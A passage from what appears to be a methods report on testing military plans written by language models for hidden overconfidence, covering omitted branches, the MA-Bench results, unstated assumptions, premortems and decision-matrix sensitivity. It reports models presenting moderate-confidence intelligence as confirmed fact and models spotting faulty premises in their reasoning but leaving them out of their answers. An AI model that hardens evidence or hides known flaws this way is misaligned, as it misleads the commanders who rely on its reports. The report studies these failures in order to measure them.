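The omitted share is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. As with other expert estimates, the experts should finish the set before they see any draft. Two people then check each draft against the set. A development should count as treated only if the plan includes a response to it. Otherwise a model could reach an omitted share of zero just by listing every development in one sentence.

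An omitted share of 0.20 doesn't mean that the plan is overconfident by 0.20, because a brigade can succeed in a situation it never planned for. Suppose it would succeed 80% of the time when the enemy does something the plan treats, and 30% of the time otherwise. Its overall chance is

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.70

A reader who considers only the listed responses would put the chance of success at 0.80 and be overconfident by 0.10. This error is the omitted share multiplied by the difference between the two success rates, 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.30).

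Readers may allow for some of what is missing. To find out how much, the evaluator can borrow the fault-tree design and ask officers who have read the plan how likely the enemy is to do something it doesn't cover. If they say 0.05 and the experts' figure is 0.20, the officers have underestimated the chance by 0.15. A comparison group should read a version with the two missing responses added and estimate how likely the enemy is to choose either one. If they say 0.18, most of the 0.15 comes from the omission and not from a disagreement with the experts about the enemy. Nobody appears to have tried either measure on plans written by language models.

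### Weak points of a reference set

Experts forget things too, so the set should include "anything else" with its own probability. If the experts give that 0.10 and scale the five named responses down to a total of 0.90, the named responses that the plan omits total 0.18, and the full omitted share could be as high as 0.28. The mechanics' results suggest that experts will set "anything else" too low, which makes plans look more complete than they are.

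Two groups of experts can list developments separately to give a rough estimate of how many the set is missing. If one group lists 8, the other lists 10, and 5 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 8 × 10 / 5 = 16. The groups have named 13 between them, so about three are missing. Officers with the same training are likely to overlook the same developments, which would make the estimate too low. If a draft contains a sensible branch that no expert thought of, the experts should give it a probability without knowing where it came from, and the evaluator should rescore every draft against the enlarged set.

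*Overlapping branches* inflate the sum. Suppose the experts give artillery fire a 0.50 chance and an attack by the reserve a 0.40 chance, with a 0.20 chance of both. The chances of artillery fire and a reserve attack add up to 0.90, but the chance that at least one happens is 0.70. The evaluator can avoid this by splitting the possibilities into artillery alone (0.30), the reserve alone (0.20), both (0.20) and neither (0.30). This may also expose a gap in the plan. Engineers who could replace damaged sections under artillery fire may not be able to while tanks are also attacking the site, so a plan that deals with each threat separately may not deal with both at once.

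The probabilities also depend on how finely the list divides the possibilities. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) reports that people judged a branch more important when the chart showed it as two separate branches. An evaluator could give half the experts a coarser version of the list and measure how much the omitted share changes.

A rare development can matter more than all the common ones. In the river example, the experts gave the dam only a 0.08 chance, but they put the loss at 100 because a flood could strand the leading battalions. Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding the results gives 16.3. The two untreated responses account for 9.2 of that, so the plan omits 20% of the probability but 56% of the expected loss. Estimates of loss are even more debatable than estimates of probability, so the evaluator should report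 both shares and name any omitted development that would be ruinous.

Adding missing branches to a plan with their probabilities can make readers less cautious. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) found across a series of experiments that people judged an outcome less likely when they saw the separate probability of each way it could happen. In one experiment, all 390 participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Those who also saw that figure split among seven kinds of flea, at about 8% each, judged infection less likely. Listing causes without numbers usually makes an outcome seem more likely, as support theory predicts. A staff that adds "dam opened upstream (8%)" to a plan should therefore test whether it makes readers more or less cautious.

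### How MA-Bench grades a mission analysis

The largest public test of omissions in planning documents, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026), uses importance ratings instead of probabilities. Language models write mission analysis briefs for ten invented crises set in real places. In one, the United States is preparing to protect civilians in Cuba. Planning experts wrote a packet of ten to twelve documents for each crisis, including intelligence summaries, orders, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. Some reports in the packets are unconfirmed and some figures conflict.

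The experts also wrote 1,257 yes-or-no items for grading the briefs. Of these, 1,100 are requirements, such as stating that the President has declared a no-fly zone. The other 157 describe mistakes, and a brief loses points for making them. A requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on its importance, and a mistake costs 5 or 9. The score is

*S* = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) / points for all requirements

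A perfect brief scores 1. Take a scenario with three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one mistake that deducts 9. A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14 / 16 = 0.875. A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores 7 / 16 = 0.44, and one that makes the mistake and meets none scores −0.56.

The total score mostly measures coverage. Across the benchmark, requirements add up to 7,196 points and mistakes deduct up to 1,085, so a brief that met every requirement and made every listed mistake would still score about 0.85. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that partial credit must not offset the worst mistakes, but in the formula, meeting one critical requirement exactly cancels one of them.

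GPT-5.6 graded the briefs without seeing the packets, using the correct answer written into each item. Four planners with joint military education credentials checked a sample of its verdicts. On the 164 verdicts where the planners had a majority view, GPT-5.6's kappa with that majority was 0.54, while the average kappa between pairs of planners was 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the briefs and ranked the models in almost the same order.

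### What the models left out

Twenty models each wrote at least three briefs per crisis, with a limit of 3,000 words. Muse Spark 1.3 did best, getting 62% of the items right and scoring 0.574. Grok 4.6 scored 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514, but the test covered only ten crises, so the margins of error are about ±0.08 and the order of these three is uncertain. Gemma 4 31B came last with 0.302.

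The models met 58.1% of requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49.0% when they had to combine several facts, and 33.4% when they had to infer a judgment that the packet did not state. The table gives results by planning step for sixteen of the models. It omits four smaller or older ones that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran to compare models within a family.

| Planning step | Requirements met | Listed mistakes made | Mistakes listed |
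|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 71.9% | 21.2% | 31 |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66.2% | 22.3% | 15 |
| Restated mission | 54.9% | 25.3% | 15 |
| Known facts | 49.0% | 44.4% | 13 |
| Operational environment and threat | 47.5% | 27.3% | 18 |
| Risk | 45.8% | 23.6% | 11 |
| Assumptions | 42.3% | 29.3% | 15 |
| Tasks | 41.5% | 22.4% | 12 |
| Forces and resources | 40.9% | 28.4% | 16 |
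| Objectives and criteria for comparing options | 39.1% | 37.3% | 8 |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38.0% | 59.3% | 1 |
| Information requirements | 30.7% | 14.8% | 2 |

The two steps with the lowest coverage, decision points and information requirements, are the most closely related to missing branches. A decision point is a moment when the commander may have to choose, for instance, whether to switch to a branch, and an information requirement is something the commander needs to know before choosing. In the Cuban crisis, the President has ordered planning for landings and regime change but has not approved either. One brief by Claude Opus 5 included a question about whether an aircraft carrier group would be available, but none about whether the plans for those two branches were ready. It also didn't connect the carrier question to the recommendation the commander would have to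 make about the branches.

Mission analysis comes before courses of action are developed, so a brief at this stage can reasonably lack detailed branches. The prompt also asked for the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous courses of action", so a model that followed it could describe two enemy options where an expert might list five. An evaluator using the omitted share should separate omissions caused by the format from those caused by the model.

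Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the 31,882 failed requirements by searching for keywords in the judge's explanations. About 60% were outright omissions, 8% were incomplete answers and under 2% were wrong or unsupported statements. The keyword search left 28% unclassified. Omissions made up 54% to 66% of failures for every model. Checking whether each sentence in a brief is true would therefore miss most of what the experts found lacking.

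Some of these omissions come from the word limit. The researchers discarded everything after 3,000 words, which cut the end off 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs. When they ran the models again without a limit, the average score rose by 0.098 and Claude Opus 5's rose from 0.514 to 0.699. The discarded text is only part of the explanation. GPT-6 Astra never reached the limit but still gained 0.078 without it, apparently because it had left things out to keep its briefs short. The models were still weak on the two lowest steps in the 285 briefs that stayed under the limit, where they met 28% of information requirements and 36% of those on decision points.

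A commander reading only the short version can't tell whether the model left something out for lack of space or failed to identify it. An evaluator can find out by asking the model for both a short and a long version. If a danger appears only in the long version, the model needs better instructions about priorities, but if it appears in neither, the remedy is better analysis or another planner.

Many omissions have nothing to do with overconfidence. Another requirement in the Cuban crisis was to name the seven foreign governments that had offered help. The brief by Claude Opus 5 failed this item because it referred only to "willing regional partners", but it also said that the terms still had to be agreed, so it was vague without being overconfident. Leaving out the tension between protecting civilians now and planning for regime change is different, because a reader could conclude that the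 mission is simpler than it is. To use MA-Bench as a test of implied overconfidence, officers would first have to mark the requirements whose absence makes a plan look safer or more certain. A plan can also omit a premise it depends on, which needs a separate test.

### Hardening in a single document

The penalised items measure overconfidence more directly, because some of them describe hardening. For example, in a crisis called Jagged Anvil, the intelligence summary attributes hostile acts to Iranian proxies with moderate confidence and notes that this is an assessment, not a finding. A brief that presents the attribution as confirmed fact loses 9 points.

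The models made 25.9% of the lesser mistakes and 28.3% of the critical ones, or about four per brief. Excluding the single item on decision points, the rate was highest on the known-facts step, at 44.4%, even though the prompt included instructions to distinguish assumptions sharply from facts and to state any gaps in the sources.

The 44.4% figure comes from just 13 items, and the published results don't show how many of them concern hardening rather than other errors, such as breaking a constraint. It therefore shouldn't be read as the rate at which models harden uncertain reports. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues put the Iranian attribution in the assumptions category, where the rate was 29.3%.

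The items and every verdict are public, so an evaluator could isolate hardening. Two officers would read the 157 penalised items without seeing the results and pick out those that describe hardening. The evaluator would then calculate how often each model made those mistakes, averaging within each crisis first because several items may depend on the same report. If only 20 or 30 items qualify, the results may show that models harden evidence but not which model does so most.

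The verdicts on penalised items need checking first, because the judge agreed least with the planners on these. Its kappa was 0.37 on the lesser mistakes and 0.21 on the critical ones. The published percentages imply that the planners' majority found 7 mistakes in 42 verdicts, while the judge found 19. In their notes, the planners attributed the low agreement to confusing labels, since "pass" on a penalised item means that the mistake is present. Before grading the benchmark, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected 13 items whose labels were reversed, so the final verdicts may be better than the sample suggests.

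The grading method also tends to inflate the count. The judge lists only the items that a brief fails, and every unlisted item counts as a pass. Passing a penalised item means making the mistake it describes, so if the judge overlooks one, the brief is counted as making a mistake it may not have made. Nine briefs by Claude Fable 5.1 can be used to check for this because a content filter cut them off, and the model's shortest brief was only 101 words long. A text that short can hardly contain many of the listed mistakes, so a verdict that found many would point to a fault in the grading.

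Mistakes and coverage should have separate scores. Kimi K3 met 50.7% of requirements and made 5.0 listed mistakes per brief, while GPT-6 Astra met 48.9% and made 3.1. Their overall scores were almost equal (0.481 and 0.485), but a commander worried about false certainty would prefer GPT-6 Astra. A test of hardening also needs items with firm evidence, because otherwise a model could avoid every penalty by describing everything as unconfirmed.

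It is unknown whether human staffs do any better. The planners graded briefs but wrote none, because a single brief would take a planning team a week or more. In a smaller, quicker comparison, officers could write only the known-facts and assumptions sections for two or three crises, under the same word limit. It would be best if outsiders ran it, since three of the four researchers behind MA-Bench work for Scale AI, which also sells planning tools. Scale Labs found a similar tendency in medicine with *CliniCARE-Bench*, a benchmark it published in August 2026. All 16 systems it tested on 750 patient cases committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed.

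Counting hardened claims doesn't measure how much each one changes a reader's probability estimate. For the Iranian attribution, the evaluator could ask experts who have read the intelligence summary how likely it is that proxies were responsible. American intelligence analysts use "moderate confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, not its probability, so the evaluator can't infer a probability from that phrase. Suppose the experts say 0.65, officers who read a brief with the original wording say 0.70, and officers who read the hardened version say 0.90. The hardened version is overconfident by 0.25, of which 0.20 comes from the hardening. If a model hardens three in ten such assessments, with the same effect each time, this adds 0.06 to its average overconfidence across all such assessments. Doubts can also disappear gradually over successive versions of an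 estimate, which a test of single briefs cannot detect.

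## Finding unstated assumptions

On 18 July 2025, a team at the US Army War College used a language model in a planning game about the Pacific. The organisers discouraged this at first, but as soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked the tool, a Scale AI product called Donovan that ran GPT-4o, for ideas. Its plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources, and the team based its thinking on that plan. Thirty minutes into play, the officers realised the plan was flawed, but one of them still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing the plan.

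Their evidence, which they call "anecdotal and experiential", comes from one team using a model that newer ones surpassed long ago, so it cannot show how often this happens. The example still illustrates why omitted conditions need their own test. The plan could work only if the force had enough resources, but nobody had written that condition down, so a reviewer who checked each sentence might have passed the plan.

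### What makes an assumption matter

American doctrine has traditionally required an assumption to be valid, meaning likely to be true, and necessary, meaning planning cannot continue without it. A staff can apply these tests only to assumptions it has noticed, and it can miss others by classing them as facts. Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, quotes joint doctrine of the time, which defined a fact as information "known to be true". Army usage also includes what the staff only believes to be true. If a staff believes the far bank is firm and lists that as a fact, nobody will test it as an assumption.

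Assumption-Based Planning, a method RAND researchers developed for the Army's long-range planning, avoids this problem by ignoring the label. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that a plan depends on, however certain it seems. It counts "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption because somebody had to estimate the number indirectly.

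The method then checks whether each assumption is important, meaning that its negation would force significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls the important ones "load-bearing", which is a better name because the test is narrower than ordinary importance. For example, the Army's doctrine writers assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army spends a lot preparing for that, but it would operate the same way alone, so the assumption isn't load-bearing. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective is load-bearing, because the concept wouldn't work without it.

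Dewar and colleagues examined draft Army doctrine from September 1990 and agreed with its writers that it made 23 assumptions, of which the documents stated 15. Of the nine examples the researchers published, they thought only the unstated ones were arguably important. This single case suggests that a plan's own list of assumptions may be a poor guide to what the plan depends on.

A reviewer can find unstated assumptions by working back from the choices in a plan. "We will stress offensive operations" makes sense only under certain conditions, so the reviewer can ask what those are. A reviewer can learn much less from "We will produce the highest quality soldiers", because no army would choose the opposite.

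For each vulnerable assumption, planners then pick a *signpost*, an event or threshold that indicates the assumption is failing. They may also take a *shaping action* to keep the assumption true or a *hedging action* to prepare in case it fails. At the river, an engineer's report of soft ground on the far bank would be a signpost. Laying metal trackway there would be a shaping action, and preparing a second crossing site would be a hedging action.

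### The negation test

The procedure below uses these ideas to test a finished document. It combines existing methods, and nobody appears to have tried it on plans written by language models.

1. Write down the plan's main claim and the definition of success.
2. List every premise the claim needs, working back from each choice, time and place in the plan.
3. Suppose that each premise is false, and ask whether the plan still works.
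4. If it doesn't, ask whether a plausible event could make the premise false before the deadline.
5. Mark whether the text presents each remaining premise as an assumption, presents it as a fact or forecast, or leaves it out.
6. Check whether the plan names an indicator that would give warning (a signpost) and a branch to follow if the premise fails.

Here are five premises behind the claim that the brigade will secure the river crossing by H+12.

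| Premise | Does the plan work without it? | Could it plausibly fail? | Treatment in the draft | Indicator or branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The far bank can bear tanks | No | Yes, nobody has checked | Left out | Neither |
| The bridge is ready by H+10 | No | Yes, building often takes longer | Forecast | Neither |
| The tank reserve stays away until H+12 | Probably not | Yes, it has had two days to move | Fact | Neither |
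| The near bank can bear tanks | No | Very unlikely, engineers checked it | Left out | Neither |
| The site has enough spare bridge sections | Yes, unless artillery hits the bridge | Yes | Fact | Neither |

The first three assumptions are load-bearing and vulnerable, and the draft gives the commander no warning sign or alternative for any of them. The assumption about the near bank is load-bearing but not vulnerable, so omitting it does no harm. The assumption about the spare sections matters only to the branch for artillery damage, which the evaluator should test as a separate small plan.

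The third step is harder than it looks because a premise can be false by a little or a lot. If the bridge is ready five minutes late, the brigade can probably still meet its deadline, but not if it is ready four hours late. The evaluator should write down a specific, plausible failure, such as "the bridge is ready at H+12", before asking whether the plan still works. Two officers should answer separately, since the answer is a judgment.

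To avoid counting hardening and missing branches twice, the evaluator should report only the premises that the text leaves out entirely as new findings.

### Key assumptions checks and premortems

The second step depends on someone thinking of the premises. Intelligence analysts have a technique for this called a key assumptions check, in which they write out the assumptions behind a judgment and question each one. The evidence that it helps is limited. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes a review of a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques, which include this check, considered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. But some of them still left their key assumptions unclear, and more careful analysts may be more likely to use the techniques. RAND suggested controlled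 experiments.

Researchers have tested the premortem more directly. In this exercise, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a leader tells the team that its plan has failed spectacularly. Each member independently writes down possible reasons for the failure, and then they take turns sharing them.

*The premortem*, an online review that calls the academic literature "thin", corrects a popular claim about the method. Writers often cite a 1989 experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. In fact the participants gave about 30% more reasons, and nobody assessed whether the reasons were good. Two later experiments are more useful:

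- A premortem lowered 178 students' confidence in an epidemic lockdown plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did.
- In a study of 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, teams that held a premortem found more risks that expert judges rated as both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed.

The test closest to staff work is an experiment with 52 Army cadets, reported in the thesis *Improving Planning*. Their teams completed six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military way of evaluating plans. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less on their first idea, and took no longer. The premortem's advantage over imagining a worst case was less consistent, as it produced more reasons for failure in one experiment but not in another.

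Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results or worked on their own goals. Doing a premortem reduced their confidence, but it also led them to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. It didn't make them more likely to do anything to improve their results. A military staff might similarly produce a long list of enemy actions and bad weather without mentioning mistakes its own bridging company could make. The evaluator should therefore ask separately what the force itself could get wrong.

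A premortem can also worsen calibration by lowering confidence in a sound plan. For measurement, it is best used to produce candidate premises, which the negation test can then sort.

### Officers or a second model as the finder

A second language model could list possible unstated assumptions for hundreds of plans, but most of the evidence that models can do this comes from software. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) tested models on 180 examples of generated code containing 676 implicit assumptions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found 75% of them, and 80% of the assumptions it listed were correct. GPT-4o did better, but it had also written the reference answers. A simple method that used only the code comments found 18%, so most of the assumptions were not stated there.

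*HiddenLens* (2026) did the same for written software requirements, which are closer to staff prose. It had an F1 score of 0.79, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real assumptions found with the share of findings that are real. The Qwen model's F1 on code was 0.77.

Models also list premises that don't matter. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), 32.2% of the reconstructed arguments included premises that the conclusion did not need. The researchers translated the arguments into formal logic and used a solver to remove any premise that no valid proof relied on. This resembles the negation test, but a plan for a river crossing can't be written as a proof, so officers have to remove the unneeded premises themselves.

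*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) warns that a model asked to put a weak plan in its strongest form may quietly fill the gaps and then approve the improved version. The tutorial recommends asking the model to list any repairs separately. Each repair also points to something the plan needed but lacked.

Asking the drafting model what its plan depends on would be simpler. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with forecasts in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*. They define a crux as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They asked models to name the cruxes in advance, then compared these with the questions on which the finished forecasts disagreed.

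Reber and colleagues grouped similar questions about 59 college basketball games, and 13.4% of the groups contained both a predicted crux and an actual one. Shuffling the two labels at random gave 39.2%. The models had read the same scouting reports that the forecasts used, so missing information doesn't explain the result. Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better, but recovered only 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparing many forecasts. The main tests used small models, and the researchers leave open how to find cruxes in open-ended work such as plans.

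An evaluator could still borrow the method by having a model draft the same plan nine times and looking for premises on which the drafts differ. This comparison can't reveal a premise that all nine drafts share, such as that the far bank is firm, so the negation test is still necessary.

The model's written reasoning is also worth searching when the evaluator can see it. *RPCBench* (2026) tested models on recommendation requests that contained faulty premises. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses (21%), the model identified the faulty premise in its reasoning but not in its answer.

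Officers also miss things. Wilcox and Metcalf describe another War College exercise, on 1 July 2025, in which student strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator, who had seen other students make the same omission, pointed it out. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models are by design unable to raise considerations that nothing in the material suggests. One exercise cannot establish that, and a model asked directly what was missing might have named Taiwan. The more practical lesson is to include a reviewer who took no part in the drafting.

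No published study appears to compare how well officers and a second model find unstated assumptions in the same plans. An evaluator could do this with plans that list their assumptions. The evaluator would remove the lists, then have officers and a model from a different family than the one that drafted the plans search them independently. The evaluator would score both on the share of removed assumptions they recover and the share of their other suggestions that pass the negation test.

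Until someone runs that comparison, it makes sense to use both. Officers should write their own lists before seeing the model's, or they may anchor on it as the War College team did. The combined list can then go to a fresh reader under the heading Dewar recommends, "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". In his experience, some of the most critical hidden assumptions are found when an outsider adds something that seemed too obvious to mention.

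### How often models disclose what they assume

This searching would be unnecessary if models volunteered their assumptions. Sadi and colleagues tested for a similar behavior by removing a necessary detail from factual questions. The five models attempted 471 answers to the incomplete questions, but they stated an assumption or noted that something was missing before answering in only 27 cases (5.7%).

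That figure leaves out the third of incomplete prompts on which the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. If those are included, the models alerted the user on 266 of 710 prompts, or about 37%. The researchers also counted disclosures by searching for set phrases, which would miss unusual wording and any caveat that came after the answer.

Like the study's hedging figures, the 5.7% should not be used as an estimate for military plans. The models also had their reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. A heading for assumptions might prompt more disclosure in a staff document, but it doesn't guarantee the right contents, as shown by the 42.3% coverage that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found on the assumptions step.

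Models writing military plans probably don't reliably volunteer assumptions they could state if asked. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites other research in which models often flagged an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answered directly. An omission can also be harmless, because a model may allow for soft ground without mentioning it. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tested AI agents on requirements that users had left unstated, the best model met all of them in 48.3% of scenarios.

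The paired design proposed for testing wording can also measure how often a model discloses gaps in the information behind its plans. The evaluator removes one report from the packet, such as the engineers' report on the near bank. Each draft falls into one of four groups: the model asks for the information, states an assumption, allows for both possibilities, or proceeds as if the bank were firm. The share in the last group is the planning equivalent of the undisclosed guesses in the question-answering study. Repeating the test with ten different reports would show whether the model discloses some kinds of gap more often than others.

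### When several assumptions must all hold

Assumptions that each look safe can add up to a risky plan. Suppose a resupply plan says, "The convoy delivers fuel to the brigade by 0600." This requires six things:

- The depot has the fuel.
- Enough tankers are working.
- The escort arrives on time.
- The road stays open.
- A bridge on the route can carry loaded tankers.
- The brigade is still at the meeting point.

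Each has a 0.90 chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is

0.90⁶ ≈ 0.53

The six assumptions may not be independent, since one storm could close the road and delay the escort. Suppose each assumption fails on 10 nights out of 100. If all the failures fall on the same 10 nights, every assumption holds on the other 90. If no two failures fall on the same night, every assumption holds on only 40. An evaluator who doesn't know how the failures are related can say only that the chance of all six holding is between 0.40 and 0.90.

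The probability that all the assumptions hold is at most the probability of the least likely one. It is at least 1 minus the sum of their failure probabilities, or zero if that sum is more than 1.

A plausible shared cause gives a result in between. Suppose the weather is bad on one night in five. Each assumption has a 0.60 chance of holding in bad weather and 0.975 otherwise, which still averages 0.90. The chance that all six hold is then

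0.2 × 0.60⁶ + 0.8 × 0.975⁶ ≈ 0.70

If the plan mentions none of the six assumptions, its reader sees one unqualified sentence about a delivery. Nothing prompts the reader to multiply probabilities, and even someone who thinks of the road would lower the estimate only to 0.90. Suppose readers end up 95% sure.

| How the failures are related | Chance that all six hold | Minimum overconfidence at 0.95 |
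|---|---|---|
| Never on the same night | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Independent | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Partly caused by bad weather | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Always on the same nights | 0.90 | 0.05 |

These figures are minimums because the convoy could still fail with all six assumptions intact, for example by taking a wrong turn. The readers are overconfident in every row, so the evaluator can call them overconfident without knowing how the failures are related, but would need to know that to say how large the error is.

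Asking experts about the assumptions in sequence narrows the range. They first estimate the chance that the depot has the fuel, then the chance that enough tankers work *if* it does, and so on. Multiplying these estimates gives a joint probability that accounts for the dependence between the assumptions. As with missing branches, a comparison group that reads a version listing the six assumptions would show how much of the implied overconfidence comes from leaving them unstated.

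Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's premises can also make a sound plan look likely to fail. Twenty independent premises with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.36. If the correct probability for each is 0.999, the joint probability is 0.98. Few people can reliably tell 0.95 from 0.999 by intuition, so an evaluator who keeps adding nearly certain premises can make almost any plan appear overconfident.

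### When to stop listing assumptions

Dewar writes that any significant plan contains "dozens or hundreds" of assumptions, most of them trivial, such as the sun rising tomorrow. Dewar and colleagues set no fixed limit, though they call 2,000 "clearly too many". If the list gets too long, they suggest keeping only the more important assumptions. They prefer to do this after the vulnerability test, which removes many assumptions anyway. The test can remove more when the plan's deadline is near, because much less can change in twelve hours than in thirty years.

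Probability gives a more exact rule. Leaving out a set of premises can raise the calculated chance that everything holds by no more than the sum of their failure probabilities. Twenty premises that each have a 0.001 chance of failing can therefore change the result by at most 0.02, however they are related. The evaluator can use this as follows:

1. Decide how much error is acceptable, such as 0.05.
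2. Rank the load-bearing premises by their chance of failing.
3. Drop them from the least likely to fail upwards, as long as the dropped probabilities add up to less than 0.05.
4. Put back any premise whose failure would be ruinous, whatever its probability.

This rule allows leaving out the assumption that the sun will rise, but not any of the convoy's six assumptions, because each of those has a 0.10 chance of failing.

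The rule covers only premises that somebody has thought of, so the search for them needs its own stopping point. One option is to stop when a new reviewer, working alone, adds no premise that survives the negation test and has more than a 0.01 chance of failing. The evaluator should set both thresholds before seeing any draft and use them for every model, because a longer search will make any plan look worse. When a staff uses the list for a real operation, Dewar and colleagues would have the leadership make or authorise any cuts to it, since each cut removes a danger from the planners' view.

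## Testing course-of-action comparisons and risk ratings

A staff can list every assumption behind its options and still leave out the uncertainty when it condenses them into a table. A score of 21 points for one course of action and 20 for another, or a risk marked "Low", looks precise but doesn't show the commander how easily the result could have been different. An evaluator can test this by changing the inputs and checking whether the scores or ratings change.

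### How a weighted matrix picks a winner

In a weighted decision matrix, the staff rates each course of action on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight for that criterion's importance, and adds up the products. Suppose the brigade's staff rates two crossing sites from 1 to 3, where higher is better.

| Criterion | Weight | A's rating | B's rating | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
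| Low casualties | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Speed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Surprise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of supply | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 21 | 20 |

A draft based on this table might read, "Course A scored highest and is the recommended option." That sentence gives a reader no reason to doubt the ranking, although nobody has stated how sure the staff is of it.

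Small changes to the ratings or weights can reverse the ranking. A's simplicity rating is already at the minimum, but any of its other four ratings could be a point lower. Taking a point off casualties, speed or surprise would put B first, and taking one off ease of supply would produce a tie. If every criterion counted equally, both courses would score 11, so A leads only because casualties carry more weight than speed. Swapping those two weights would put B ahead by 21 to 20.

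The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a staff reference guide from December 2020, calls a decision matrix "a starting point for dialogue" between commander and staff, and says there is no best way to score the criteria. In one of its techniques, staffs give each course of action a value from 1 to 10 on each criterion and add up the values. The guide warns that this can distort the differences, to the point of making "one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty". It therefore advises staffs to show the commander the definitions and raw scores as well as the totals.

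An article in Army Chemical Review (2016) shows that changing one weight can change which course of action wins. It ranks two courses on four criteria, with 1 as the better rank, so the lower weighted total wins. With weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1, both score 18, and the staff recommends course A because it ranks better on the most important criterion. If the top weight is 5 instead of 6, B wins by 16 to 17. The article concludes that staffs cannot rely on the decision matrix alone, because its inputs are largely subjective. An April 2016 change to the U.S. Army's official instructions, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), corrected "errors in how to weight evaluation criteria". An evaluator should start by checking the arithmetic and whether high or low scores should win.

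### The reversal rate

The *reversal rate* is the share of plausible versions of a matrix in which some other course beats the recommended one. To calculate it, the evaluator sets a plausible range for each rating and weight, then draws a random value from each range and recalculates the totals a few thousand times. The evaluator should count ties separately.

The ranges can come from officers who rate the courses separately, or from the raw data. If a 3 for casualties means fewer than 50, and the staff's estimate runs from 45 to 60, then both 2 and 3 are plausible ratings. Such estimates are often imprecise. The Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that studies the history of combat, says American doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, although war games rely heavily on these estimates. According to the U.S. Army guide, staffs commonly estimate casualties with one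 of many versions of a calculator, and leaders then adjust the results for factors such as morale. Running two of the calculators would give the evaluator a rough range.

Suppose each rating of the two crossing sites has a 10% chance of being one point too high and a 10% chance of being one point too low, except that a rating at either end of the scale can be wrong in only one direction. If the errors are independent and the weights stay fixed, A comes first in 61% of versions of the comparison, ties in 12% and loses in 27%. The reversal rate is therefore 27%, even though each rating is at least 80% likely to be right.

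However, the errors may not be independent. A staff officer who is too optimistic about casualties at one site is probably too optimistic about casualties at the other, and errors that raise both ratings equally don't change A's lead. The evaluator should run the calculation once with independent errors and once with shared errors, and report both rates.

To compare this stability with what the wording implies, the evaluator can ask officers who have read the recommendation, "If another staff rated these courses from the same evidence, how likely is it that course A would come first?" If they say 90% and A stays first in 61% of versions, the draft overstates the stability of its ranking by 29 percentage points. Assessing whether A would succeed requires a separate reference, such as a simulated success rate.

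Besides varying the numbers in the matrix, which tests the arithmetic, the evaluator should have the model fill in the matrix again from the same evidence, perhaps 20 times, with the criteria and weights fixed. If course of action A ranks first in 14 of the 20 runs, the 95% interval for its share of first places is about 0.48 to 0.85, which is too wide to distinguish a weak favourite from a strong one. A second set of 20 runs in which the model also chooses the criteria and weights would show how much those choices add to the variation in rankings. These tests combine ordinary sensitivity analysis with repeated drafting, and nobody appears to have tried them on matrices written by language models.

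### Checking for a rigged comparison

A recommended course can also be stable because the alternatives were too weak for a fair comparison. Brender says staffs defend adding "throwaways" by saying that two of the three plans will be discarded anyway. He replies that the rejected courses should become branch plans, or deception plans that an enemy will believe because they could have worked. An evaluator can check for throwaways by asking officers who don't know which course the draft recommends whether they would be willing to carry out each one as a backup. The evaluator can also ask them to improve the losing course with one or two small changes. If moving a single engineer company would put that course first, the model probably did little to develop it.

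Including a hopeless course of action can even change which of the serious ones scores highest. Another technique in the Army guide gives the best course on each criterion 100 points, the worst 0, and the rest a proportional score. Suppose casualties have a weight of 2 and time a weight of 1.

| Course | Casualties | Hours | Total, comparing A and B | Total, comparing all three |
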